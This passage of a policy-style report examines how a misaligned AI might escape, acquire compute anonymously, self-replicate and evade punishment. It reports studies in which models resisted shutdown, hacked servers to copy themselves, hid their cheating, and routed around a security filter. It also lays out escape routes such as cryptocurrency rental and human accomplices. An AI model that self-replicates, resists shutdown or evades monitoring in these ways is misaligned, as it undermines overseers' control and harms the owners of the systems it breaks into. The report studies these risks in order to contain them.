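Decentralised networks match customers with the owners of machines and take payment in cryptocurrency. The customer needs only a digital wallet, which anyone can create without giving a name. *The Agent Economy* (2026) recommends these networks for AI agents because the big clouds require human payment methods. One such network, Akash, charged $2.73 an hour for an H100, according to an article on its own site (Narahari, *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, 2026). That is within a cent of the October transaction price, so an anonymous buyer need not pay extra. Customers can rent copies of open models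 in a similar way. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) gives the example of Venice.ai, which sells the use of such models for cryptocurrency and doesn't require an account.

An AI that stole access to computers wouldn't have to meet a seller's requirements. In 2024 the security company Sysdig described attackers who used stolen passwords to run AI models through other people's cloud accounts, and estimated that this could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. Someone is likely to notice a bill of that size within weeks, so an AI that relied on stolen accounts would have to keep finding new ones.

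As of mid-2025, neither the United States nor the European Union had a general law requiring computing providers to check their customers' identities. The US Commerce Department had proposed a rule in January 2024 that would make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models, but had not finalized it. Even under that rule, an AI posing as an American business might have faced little checking. EU law requires cloud companies to manage security risks and online marketplaces to record their traders' identities, but it does not require an identity check on everyone who rents a server. The EU's AI Act regulates AI models and systems rather than the rental of chips.

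Both do require banks and cryptocurrency exchanges to check customers' identities, and an EU ban on anonymous accounts at cryptocurrency companies is due to take effect in July 2027. An escaped AI could therefore find it harder to open a bank account than to rent a server.

### Tests of self-replication

Researchers have tested whether models can copy themselves to new machines, usually after giving the models some of the resources they would need. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, built RepliBench, a set of tests that covers obtaining weights and compute, copying a model onto that compute, and keeping it running there. The tasks, which use simulated companies where possible, include buying compute from a cloud provider and passing an identity check.

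UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. They did best at getting money and compute, and worse at installing a copy on a new machine and keeping it there.

A model that scores 60% on separate tasks may manage the full replication process much less than 60% of the time. If it had to complete four stages in a row and had an independent 60% chance at each, it would succeed about 13% of the time (0.6^4). UK AISI presents the tests mainly as a way to rule out replication, since a model that fails an essential step probably can't replicate.

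The institute found no evidence in 2025 that models were attempting to replicate spontaneously, but a model can also copy itself because copying helps with an ordinary task. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) put models in charge of an online service on a group of machines and told them to keep it available. An automatic process kept shutting down parts of the service, and the only lasting solution was to set up a separate copy that the process did not target.

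Of the 21 models and settings, 14 never managed this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking had the highest success rate, at 70%, followed by DeepSeek-V3 at 50%. Most of the others started new copies, but many kept adding them to the service that was being shut down. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash started too many copies in 80% of runs and escaped the shutdowns in only 20%. Most of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The results show that an ordinary instruction can lead a model to copy itself, but the models already had access to the machines, so the test did not measure whether they could obtain hardware on their own.

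In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), the American non-profit Palisade Research tested whether models could steal the hardware. It told agents to break into a server and install a working copy of a model there. The Qwen models, which have open weights, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. The table shows how often the new copy worked. The last column counts refusals as failures.

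| Model running the agent | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |

In a separate run, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, with each new copy breaking into the next machine. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

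The targets were easy because each had one deliberate weakness, no defences and a suitable chip. Most badly protected servers on the internet have no AI chips, and companies that own such chips have a strong incentive to guard them. The results are still a serious warning because success rates for Anthropic's models rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. Refusals offer limited protection because, according to UK AISI, people can cheaply remove them from models with open weights.

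Companies have nevertheless given replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues point out that Anthropic no longer lists it among the abilities that trigger stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI's equivalent rules no longer make a model's release depend on it.

### Whether identity checks still stop a model

Palisade's agents never had to prove who they were. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February, reviewed the evidence and concluded that models could not reliably pass identity checks to get cloud computing. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reached much the same conclusion in August.

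This evidence is already old. Both publications relied on RepliBench results from 2025, and Bengio and colleagues showed scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. UK AISI's online list of publications included no newer replication scores in late October 2026. Models improved quickly at Palisade's tasks, so the 2025 results are weak evidence about what the best models of December 2026 can do.

Even a perfect identity check would stop an AI only if it applied for an account itself. It could instead pay someone to open one, as North Korean workers have done, or use an existing account. The checks would still be useful, because they would force the AI to rely on a human accomplice, who might talk, or to steal an identity whose real owner might notice.

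### Agents that hold their own money

Some agents already have their own funds. Allen and colleagues use the term *unstoppable autonomous agents* for agents that nobody can shut down and that may control cryptocurrency wallets and social media accounts. Someone might release such an agent deliberately, or an ordinary agent might escape and copy itself. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes a similar agent that earns money online, pays for its own compute and spreads across several cloud companies. The paper treats such agents as an emerging prospect, since today's agents typically depend on a human operator for compute.

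The nearest real example is Spore.fun, an experiment that began in 2024. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), its agents hold their own wallets, issue digital tokens to raise money and create successor agents. They run in *trusted execution environments*, sealed parts of a chip whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or change. Each agent's wallet key stays there, so nobody else can spend its money.

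A sealed program still stops when the machine's owner turns off the power, so "unstoppable" is an exaggeration. The agent can keep its records and money on a *blockchain*, a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain and no single one can shut down. But a large model can't practically run there, because every computer in the network would have to repeat every calculation. It has to run on ordinary chips that somebody owns. An agent could reduce the risk of being shut down by keeping copies with several owners, but it would have to pay each of them.

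Its money could also be frozen or lose value. Allen and colleagues note that the new payment systems for agents mostly use *stablecoins*, digital tokens with a value tied to the dollar. Circle and Tether, the companies that issue the two best-known stablecoins, can freeze them and do so when sanctions authorities ask. An agent could hold bitcoin instead, which no company can freeze in this way, but a fall in the price might leave it unable to pay for its chips. It also needs people to keep buying whatever it sells, and some of the Spore.fun agents died out under market pressure.

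American rules on cryptocurrency mostly apply to the businesses that exchange it for ordinary money. An agent that earns cryptocurrency and spends it directly on computing doesn't need these businesses. This removes much of the protection that checks by banks would otherwise provide, although investigators can still follow payments on a public blockchain.

Ordinary payment companies are also making it easier for agents to spend money. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) lists products from companies including Visa, Mastercard and Stripe. These products generally let an agent buy things for a customer, so a bank knows whose account the agent is using and can block it. A misaligned agent could still spend its user's money on a server before the user checked the statement.

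### Choke points in the supply of chips

Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, and three companies produce almost all of the specialised memory the chips need. An escaped AI could not realistically replace this supply chain in secret. If these companies and their governments worked together, they could keep new chips away from any buyer they distrusted.

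Cutting off new chip supplies would do little to stop a copy that rents chips already in use. The H100 was still one of the standard rental chips four years after its introduction, so a cutoff might take years to affect a small group of copies. Controlling manufacturing is much more useful for preventing an AI from acquiring huge computing power of its own.

The owners of large data centres can act faster. A rack for one of the biggest models needs liquid cooling, which an ordinary office or server room can't provide. A customer spending $3 million or more a year on one rack will normally have to negotiate a contract, and the seller has good reason to find out who is paying. Checking the identity of everyone who rents hardware on this scale would inconvenience relatively few customers.

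The chip shortage of 2026 has made anonymous rental harder. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists H100s as sold out for immediate rental from February to April. Longer contracts were still available, but those of three months or more typically required 25% payment in advance. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that H100 rental prices had risen by 40%. A new customer who urgently needs chips is in a poor position in such a market.

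Investigators can also act through payments, because a computing company, bank or exchange can freeze an account without knowing where the copy is. This works best against large payments, since $38 a day, the cost of renting one older chip, would hardly stand out.

### Smaller models and open weights

These choke points protect against models that need a lot of hardware, and useful models are getting smaller. In Palisade's test, Qwen3.6-27B, running on a single chip, did as well as GPT-5.4 when refusals were left out. It also did better than its larger relative Qwen3.5-122B, which used two newer chips. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes in a compact four-bit format. That fits on a good gaming card, which anyone can buy for cash, and identity checks on cloud customers can't stop an AI that runs on one at home. However, compressing a model this much can make it less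 capable, and one task is a narrow basis for comparing models.

Open weights remove another obstacle to self-copying, because an AI can download the weights to a new machine instead of transferring them from the first one. Some of Palisade's agents, most often those running on Opus 4.6, worked out on their own that they could download the Qwen weights from Hugging Face.

Open-weight models are still behind the best closed ones. UK AISI put the gap in cyber ability at 4 to 7 months in 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In July, UK AISI and its American counterpart also found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models in cyber ability. This gap gives defenders a few months to repair their systems with a stronger model before anyone can download one as capable, but hospitals and councils often take longer than that to install an update.

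The supply of chips has a less predictable effect. SemiAnalysis' index of H100 rental prices fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, then stayed almost flat as demand caught up. Sarı's median for the newest chips more than doubled between October 2024 and November 2026, partly because more powerful chips joined the group. If the shortage ends, sellers with idle machines will have less reason to turn away customers they know nothing about.

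## Punishment, sanctions and deterrence

The prospect of punishment deters many people from committing crimes, so police don't have to catch most potential offenders. Threatening punishment takes few resources and can deter people the police have never heard of. Whether a threat could deter an AI depends on the conditions under which threats change behaviour.

### Becker's model of crime

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard account in a 1968 article, *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach*. He assumed that people offend when they expect to get more from the offence than from spending their time on something else. In a simplified version, the offence brings a gain Y, the probability of capture and conviction is p, and the penalty costs the offender f:

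expected value of offending = p × (Y − f) + (1 − p) × Y = Y − pf

Suppose a clerk could steal £20,000 from an employer. A conviction would mean prison and the end of a career, which the clerk would pay £150,000 to avoid. If the chance of conviction is 20%, the expected penalty is £30,000, so the clerk would lose £10,000 on average by stealing. If the chance falls to 10%, the expected penalty is £15,000 and the clerk would gain £5,000 on average.

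In this version, doubling p has the same effect as doubling f. A government could therefore employ fewer detectives and make up for it with longer sentences. Real offenders don't seem to respond that way. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the evidence in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the certainty of capture deters more than the severity of punishment. He found little evidence that lengthening already long sentences deters enough crime to justify the cost.

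Computer crime is hard to deter because the probability of punishment is tiny. England and Wales bring about one charge per 900 recorded offences. At that rate, a hack worth £1,000 is profitable on average unless the penalty costs the hacker more than £900,000, which a court would be very unlikely to impose for so small a crime.

### What the terms mean for an AI

Suppose an AI agent could steal the same £20,000. Every term in the formula then needs a new meaning.

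| Term | With the clerk | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gain (Y) | Money to spend | Progress towards whatever the AI is pursuing |
| Probability (p) | The chance that police catch and convict the clerk | The chance that somebody notices the theft, ties it to a particular AI and can impose the penalty |
| Penalty (f) | Prison, disgrace, a lost career | Shutdown, deletion, or the loss of money and compute |
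| Offender | The clerk | The copy that acted, every copy of the model, the agent's saved files, or the company that runs it |

Tracing the act may be the hardest part of p. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) point out in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, that a threat deters only attackers who think they might be caught. They warn that AI could produce attacks whose origin is very hard to trace. When Hugging Face announced the July 2026 break-in, it did not yet know which model was responsible.

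The formula works for the clerk because the same person weighs the risk, takes the money and serves the sentence. With an AI, the copy that took the money may have finished its task and stopped long before anyone notices the theft. Deleting the model would then affect only copies that had no part in it.

The table omits retraining because it isn't a penalty in Becker's sense. A threat changes an offender's incentives but not its aims, whereas retraining changes the model itself. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) classes such changes as engineering feedback. They may prevent another theft, but the model had no stake in avoiding them when it committed the original one.

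### The case that threats will fail

An AI lacks most of the things that courts take away from people. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021) describes critics of giving AI legal standing who argue that machines cannot suffer and own nothing with which to compensate their victims. DeBardeleben adds that an AI has no career or professional standing to protect. Losing time is no threat to an AI either, because a model stored on a switched-off drive for twenty years comes back unchanged.

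Many members of the public share these doubts and want to punish AI anyway. Lima and colleagues asked 3,315 Americans about harm done by an AI program, a robot or a person in medicine or war. On a scale from 0 to 3, participants gave the machines an average punishment of 1.42, compared with 2.41 for people. They tended to disagree that punishing a machine would deter it, and disagreed even more strongly with letting it hold assets. A survey can't show how an AI would respond to punishment, but this one suggests governments could face pressure to punish AI systems even if doing so prevented nothing.

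Punishment may also be too slow to deter an AI. Kolt (2025) argued in *Governing AI Agents* that the usual ways of keeping a human agent in line, including incentives, monitoring and enforcement, may not work on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at superhuman speed and scale. The threat of a year-long court case can deter a clerk who expects to be around when it ends, but many copies of an AI run for only a few minutes.

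Generous and colleagues go furthest, arguing that economic sanctions, legal liability and even military force may lose their effect on a rogue AI once it can replicate, manipulate information and secure its own compute or energy. An AI that could do all this would be very capable. One that still has to rent chips from a company and find customers for its work depends on people who can threaten to stop dealing with it.

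### Threatening goals instead of feelings

The main reply to the sceptics is that an AI needs only a goal that a legal penalty would set back in order to respond to the threat of it. A chess program, for example, avoids moves that would lose its queen, even though it feels no fear of losing it.

Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *‘Hard AI Crime’*, developed the idea with the example of an AI trader whose goal is to maximise profit. It discovers that it can make more money by *spoofing*, which means placing large orders to mislead other traders and cancelling them before anyone can accept. Spoofing is a crime when a person does it deliberately. But nobody told the AI trader to do it or could reasonably have foreseen it, so no human is criminally responsible. Nerantzi and Sartor call cases like this *hard AI crime*.

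In their example, market manipulation brings the trader 10 units of value. The authorities detect it 20% of the time, and detection takes away 2 units through lost reputation. The expected value is therefore 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 10, or 9.6, compared with 2 for honest trading, so the trader manipulates the market. If detection also brings a sanction of 100 units, the expected value falls to 0.2 × (−92) + 0.8 × 10, or −10.4, and the trader does better by trading honestly.

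Critics of Becker have long objected that criminals misjudge risks and act on impulse. Nerantzi and Sartor reply that a machine built to maximise expected value is much closer to the offender in Becker's model than any human. They accepted in 2024 that such machines were still rare. Today's agents, built around language models, don't normally calculate the expected value of each action.

A more serious difficulty for containment is that fining the trader's user works in this example because the designers built the trader to protect the user's money. A misaligned AI pursues aims its designers did not intend, and if it is willing to bankrupt its user, fining the user won't stop it.

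In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) suggest threatening an AI with the loss of its money and compute. Losing them would set the AI back whatever its aim, because nearly every long-term aim requires both. They also built an online simulation in which readers can watch language models change their choices as the legal penalties change. Responses to simulated penalties are weak evidence about responses to real ones, but they count against the view that threats have no effect on a model's choices.

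Threatening to take away an AI's resources deters it only if it will need them later. If its whole aim is to leak one file or destroy one database, it can use up everything it has in the attempt, which leaves it with as little to lose as Hart's devils.

### Which AI to punish

Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem of copies with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If instead the twins are happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can carry on, and only punishing both will be effective.

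A penalty therefore has to fall on everything that shares the offender's aim. That could be a single copy, every copy of a model, or a group of models from several companies. Nobody can yet reliably tell which, because researchers have to infer a model's aims mostly from its behaviour.

The size of the penalty also depends on whether copies of an AI share one aim. A gang member serves his whole sentence himself. With fifty copies that share an aim, deleting the one that investigators catch removes only 2% of the group's workforce, and they would have to catch all fifty to impose the full penalty.

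### How the law punishes companies

Courts have long punished offenders without bodies, such as corporations. In the eighteenth century Lord Thurlow, England's Lord Chancellor, reputedly asked how anyone could expect a corporation to have a conscience when it had "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked". The legal scholar John Coffee took the title of his 1981 *Michigan Law Review* article, *"No Soul to Damn: No Body to Kick"*, from this remark.

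A court cannot take more from a company than the company has, and it cannot imprison the company to make up the difference. Coffee called the resulting problem the *deterrence trap*. Suppose a company worth $10 million could gain $1 million from a crime. If the chance of detection is below 10%, the expected penalty is less than $1 million even if the court takes everything, so no fine can deter the crime.

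Fines also tend not to fall on the people who made the decision. A manager who breaks the law to meet a target may have moved to another job by the time the company pays, while shareholders, employees and customers bear the cost. Coffee proposed that convicted companies hand over newly issued shares instead of cash. This would take value from the owners without using up the money the company needs to pay its staff.

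The history of corporate punishment shows that threats can influence a corporation even though it has no feelings, but they work through its human managers, who have feelings and reputations and can go to prison. If fines are too weak, prosecutors can charge the managers. If an AI ran the company, there might be no manager who knew what the AI was doing.

### Companies run by AI

Arbel and colleagues nevertheless want to build on company law. They propose a new kind of company, the *A-corp*, which identifiable humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, sign contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name.

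Whoever held the A-corp's secret digital key would control it. They could act for the A-corp and give other AI systems limited permissions, such as spending up to $100. Banks and customers would check the digital signature on each action, so they would not have to work out which copy they were dealing with. Investigators could trace any signed action back to the A-corp and its owners.

The A-corp is also meant to solve the twins problem. Its AI managers would need its money and compute for their own aims, so they would have a strong reason to keep the key away from any AI with different aims. Such an AI might waste the money or commit crimes in the company's name. A-corps that failed to keep the key from such AIs would lose their resources and go out of business. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents with consistent aims and something to lose.

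An A-corp could therefore supply one of the conditions that make people containable, but the deterrence trap would limit the threat of punishment. Suppose an A-corp has $200,000, about enough to rent an eight-chip server for a year. Fraud leads to roughly one charge per 220 recorded offences in England and Wales. If the A-corp faced the same chance of losing everything, it would still profit on average from any fraud worth more than about $900. Better records should make detection considerably more likely, but only for actions the AI signs with its key.

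An escaped AI could avoid signing anything by renting chips anonymously with cryptocurrency. Arbel and colleagues think voluntary adoption won't be enough and that governments may have to require A-corps, enforcing the rule by controlling access to resources such as American markets and compute. Enforcement would require identity checks that many sellers of computing don't yet carry out. Until they do, A-corps would mainly help govern agents whose owners already intend to obey the law.

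### Giving AI something to lose

Two of the same scholars, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, made a bolder proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). It starts from a weakness in any plan to deter a misaligned AI by threatening to shut it down. If the developer will shut down or retrain the AI on discovering its real aims, the AI faces that penalty whether or not it does any harm, so attacking adds no further penalty.

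Salib and Goldstein described the situation as a game in which humans and a misaligned AI can each leave the other alone or attack. For humans, attacking means shutting the AI down or changing its aims. For the AI, it means destroying humans or permanently taking away their power. The table shows the structure with invented numbers, giving the humans' result first.

| | AI leaves humans alone | AI attacks |
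|---|---|---|
| Humans leave AI alone | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI keeps the peace, humans get 4 by attacking and 3 by keeping the peace. If the AI attacks, humans get 1 by attacking and 0 by keeping the peace. Attacking is better for humans in both cases, and the same is true for the AI. In this *prisoner's dilemma*, both sides therefore attack and get 1 each, although peace would have given them 3 each.

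Salib and Goldstein proposed giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. They thought that a right not to suffer needless harm, like the protection some animals have, would alone do little for human safety. Contracts matter more because they let humans and AI systems trade in small steps over a long period, with little at risk in each step. If trade raises the value of peace from 3 to 6 for each side, attacking a peaceful partner, which is worth 4, is no longer the better choice. The argument resembles the claim that countries that trade heavily have less reason to go to war.

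Even with these higher payoffs, peace depends on trust. Attacking is the best response to an attack, since a payoff of 1 is better than 0, so a side that expects to be attacked will attack. An AI would have to believe that courts would uphold its rights against its developer, and people would have to believe that the AI was not just waiting for a better moment to attack.

The proposal also assumes that the AI expects to trade for a long time. Companies often replace a model within a year or two. A model that expected this would place little value on trade after its replacement, unless its developer promised to keep it running. Peace also depends on people having something to trade. If AI systems could eventually do everything more cheaply than people, they might have little reason to buy human work. This is less of a worry with a human-level AI, which would still need people to run power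 stations and make chips.

The most serious objection for containment is that property rights would give an escaped AI resources it would otherwise lack. A misaligned AI with a bank account could rent hardware openly and pay people to help it. Its developer would also have to give up the freedom to shut it down or retrain it before it did anything wrong, which is the main advantage of catching a misaligned model early. Salib and Goldstein would accept this loss because they expect the alternative to be open conflict. But the developer would probably win a conflict with a human-level AI that still runs on the developer's machines, so the loss is much harder to justify in that case.

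### The danger of making an AI fear shutdown

The threat of shutdown can deter an AI only if the AI prefers to keep running. DeBardeleben accepts that future systems might have this preference but doubts that developers should create it on purpose. An AI with this preference might resist shutdown or hide its defects, even if it has done nothing else wrong.

Nerantzi and Sartor's trader can illustrate the problem. With the sanction of 100, the expected value of manipulation is 10 − 102p, where p is the chance of detection. Honest trading earns 2, so manipulation is more profitable whenever p is below about 7.8%. A trader facing a 20% chance of detection can respond by trading honestly or by looking for a way to hide. If it cuts the chance to 5%, manipulation is worth 4.9 and is again more profitable than honest trading. A harsher sanction makes honesty more attractive but also makes hiding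 more valuable. Cutting p from 20% to 5% raises the expected value of manipulation by about 15 with a sanction of 100, and by about 150 with a sanction of 1,000.

Human criminals also have an incentive to avoid getting caught, which is why burglars wear gloves. Society can tolerate this because a person has few ways to avoid punishment after an arrest. An AI that is good at hacking may be able to alter the activity logs or disable the shutdown mechanism, and it would lose far less from being shut down if it had copied itself elsewhere.

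Some models have resisted shutdown without being trained to fear it. Arbel and colleagues recount that in tests Palisade Research published in 2025, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that the machine held their only copy and that they would never run again after a shutdown, resistance increased among those that had already resisted. The tests were artificial and the models are now old, but the results suggest that stressing the permanence of a shutdown can make a model harder to control.

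Goals make it possible to deter an AI that feels no fear, but they also give it a reason to resist shutdown. A developer might try to avoid this problem by threatening the AI with the loss of money or compute while keeping it indifferent to shutdown. It is difficult to make an AI care about one and not the other, because an AI that is switched off cannot pursue its goals.

Anthropic has offered its models reassurance instead of a threat by promising to preserve their weights after retirement, partly because some models have acted to avoid shutdown. Making retirement less final leaves a model with less to gain by resisting it. Arbel and colleagues note that the promise can work only if the aims the AI wants to protect are stored in its weights. An agent whose aims come mostly from its saved memory would have little reason to care whether its weights are preserved.

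DeBardeleben concludes that threats are useful only if people can carry them out reliably and without giving the AI new reasons to evade control. This is easiest when the AI runs on its developer's own machines, but there the developer can restrict it directly and hardly needs a threat. A threat would be much more useful against an escaped AI, but people would be far less able to carry it out.

### What the incidents of 2026 suggest

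We can compare these ideas with what agents did in the AI incidents of 2026. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) assessed how well 11 families of criminological theory fit 18 incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. Most of these incidents happened during training or testing.

Classical deterrence theory fitted the agents' behaviour poorly. It assumes that offenders think about punishment before they act, and Lemieux and Abouzeid found no evidence in the record that the agents did. The agents compared options and changed tactics when one failed, much as rational offenders would, but they bore none of the consequences, which fell on the developers, their testing partners and the victims.

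This is weaker evidence against deterrence than it may seem, because nobody appears to have threatened the agents with anything. The incidents show that agents, unlike human employees, don't fear punishment by default, but they leave open how an agent would respond to a credible threat to its money or compute.

A less familiar theory, *restrictive deterrence*, fitted better. It comes from research on street drug dealers, who responded to the police by changing how they sold drugs rather than stopping. A 2025 experiment found a similar pattern in AI. When researchers penalised a model for writing down its intention to cheat, it learned to hide the intention and kept cheating. Lemieux and Abouzeid use this result to criticise Nerantzi and Sartor's proposal. If training penalties are the only available sanction, they may teach a model to evade detection, unless developers keep the signals they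 penalise separate from the ones they monitor.

The theories that fitted best depend little on what offenders want. Under *routine activity theory*, which the sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed in 1979, a crime occurs when a likely offender meets a suitable target and nobody capable is guarding it. Later versions added people who supervise the offender and people who manage the place. For an AI agent, the supervisor could be the developer that monitors it, the guardian could be the company whose systems it might attack, and the place manager could be the operator of the website or software store it passes through. Each can prevent the crime without knowing the agent's motives.

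*Situational prevention* applies the theory by making offences harder, riskier and less rewarding. For AI agents, that means properly closed test environments, independent monitoring, and clear statements of which systems are off limits. It also means giving agents an acceptable way to stop when a task is impossible, since several broke rules after the permitted route had failed. Theories about the pressures inside organisations also fitted well, because companies had missed or mishandled early warnings.

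Developers' own experiments support this approach. OpenAI reported a hundredfold reduction when it used the set-up around its public products, and Anthropic found that clearer signs that an attack was unauthorised made Claude Opus 4.7 significantly less likely to carry it out. Both results come from particular tests, and OpenAI changed several things at once, so it isn't clear which change helped.

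Limiting opportunity can fail because an offender who finds one route blocked may take another, which criminologists call *displacement*. After a security filter stopped one AI agent from downloading a file from an Australian health agency, the agent got the same public file from a less protected server.

Lemieux and Abouzeid caution that their comparison can suggest where to put safeguards but cannot prove why the agents acted as they did. They had only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed, and no matching cases in which agents behaved well. This matters less for containment than it would in a criminal trial, because a physical or technical barrier works regardless of motive.

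### Sanctions on the people and companies behind an AI

Threats do work on the people who build AI and decide what it may do. Laws can cover an AI's conduct without treating the AI as a defendant. Kolt (2026) notes in *Superintelligence and Law* that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover certain risks from models whose conduct would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Both laws place the duties on the developer.

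Criminal law is harder to use because prosecutors usually have to prove a guilty state of mind. Nerantzi and Sartor discuss treating the decision to release an unpredictable agent as negligence in itself, so that companies couldn't avoid liability by arguing that the agent acted independently. They also propose requiring anyone who deploys such an agent to build in a way of making it obey the law, such as including legal penalties in its calculations or blocking illegal actions.

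Civil liability doesn't always require fault, but DeBardeleben points out that it affects an AI only through the choices of the organisation that runs it. The threat of damages can prevent harm only if it leads the organisation to restrict the agent's permissions, require human approval for risky actions and set up good record-keeping before the agent acts; otherwise, it only determines who pays afterwards.

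Lemieux and Abouzeid give developers the main responsibility for preventing most types of incident they studied, because developers design the training and run the monitors. They assign other preventive duties to testing partners, to the people who deploy agents, and to platforms that agents pass through. Whether a court would hold each party liable is a separate question.

Under Becker's model, current penalties often seem too small. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, so a company that saved $5 million by skipping safeguards it had promised would still be $4 million better off after paying the maximum once. The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines for developers of general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawsuits and lost customers can add to a company's losses under either law.

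If Nagin's finding applies to companies, the chance of discovery matters more than the size of the fine. Developers, unlike most suspects, hold most of the evidence and largely decide what to publish. OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the training runs behind two of the incidents it reported, and Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of four incidents. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But Lemieux and Abouzeid read its definition of such incidents as excluding nearly all the cases in their study.

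Outside investigators can raise the chance of discovery. The research group Transluce used public web records to show that AI agents had tried to probe other organisations' computers as early as March 2026, two months before the earliest agent activity that a developer had disclosed. Regular access for independent inspectors would probably deter careless companies more than another increase in the maximum fine would.

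Punishing people for an AI's actions has limits even when the evidence is good. Arbel and colleagues compare an AI's user to an employer whose worker goes on a murderous rampage. Punishing the employer makes sense if it ordered the crime or could easily have prevented it, but no employer can watch every worker all the time. The person responsible for an AI may also be abroad, bankrupt, dead or impossible to identify.

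Prosecutors can still threaten to prosecute anyone who knowingly helps a rogue AI, as they did Christina Chapman for hosting laptops for North Korean workers. If somebody steals a model's weights, a court can punish the thief and fine the developer for poor security, but neither penalty would stop the copies already running.

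## Ways in which an AI is easier to contain than a person

Most copies of an AI never leave the machines that their developer owns or rents. On those machines, the developer has more power over a misaligned AI than any prison governor has over an inmate. This is the best argument that a misaligned human-level AI would be as containable as a dangerous person, and some people think it supports the stronger conclusion that the AI would be easier to contain.

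### What a developer can do that a jailer cannot

A prisoner knows roughly what the outside world is like and can learn more from visitors, newspapers and smuggled phones, whereas an AI knows only what it learned in training and what it receives as text, images or other data. The developer can therefore give it a false date or put it to work in an invented company with invented colleagues.

The developer can also keep a transcript of everything the AI reads and writes, whereas detectives never have a complete record of a suspect's conversations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched its transcripts after learning that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The widest search covered about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then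 reviewed. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as serious.

However, a developer can record a break-in without noticing it. One of the four break-ins happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't identify it until August. The developer's control over the AI's surroundings can also fail by accident. In all four cases, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the open internet.

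A developer can stop an AI in the middle of a task and restart it from an earlier saved state. The restarted AI doesn't remember a failed escape attempt, whereas a prisoner would learn from one. The developer can therefore let the AI try repeatedly, changing one detail each time to see what affects its behavior.

An AI developer can stage the equivalent of a prisoner's temporary release thousands of times with different copies of the AI, and retrain it if it misbehaves. Prison governors have to rely on an inmate's record and their own judgement, and they find out whether they were right only after the inmate has left. The developer can also measure everything that happens inside the model as it works, although understanding the measurements is much harder.

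Human rights law almost everywhere would forbid a prison from deceiving an inmate thousands of times, reading his thoughts and altering his brain until he behaved, but so far no comparable law protects an AI from such treatment.

### Pope and Belrose's argument

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose focused on these powers in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, in which they estimated the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They compared training an AI to bringing up a child. Parents can't see or edit what is going on in a child's brain, so they rely on crude tools such as role models, rewards and punishments, yet most children grow up to be reasonably decent. AI developers can see every number in the model, and a training algorithm can calculate how to change each one to make the desired behaviour more likely. Pope and Belrose concluded that developers should be able to do considerably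 better than parents.

They also argued that training would tend to remove a secret plot. The parts of the model that kept the plot going could instead improve its performance, so training would repurpose them.

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, accepted that developers have this access but doubted that it gives them much understanding. He wrote that it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why a model writes "apple" rather than "banana". *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* also objected that there is a huge gap between having the weights and knowing what is going on in them. Training works without anyone understanding the result, which weakens this objection, but a developer who doesn't understand a change can't be sure what else it did.

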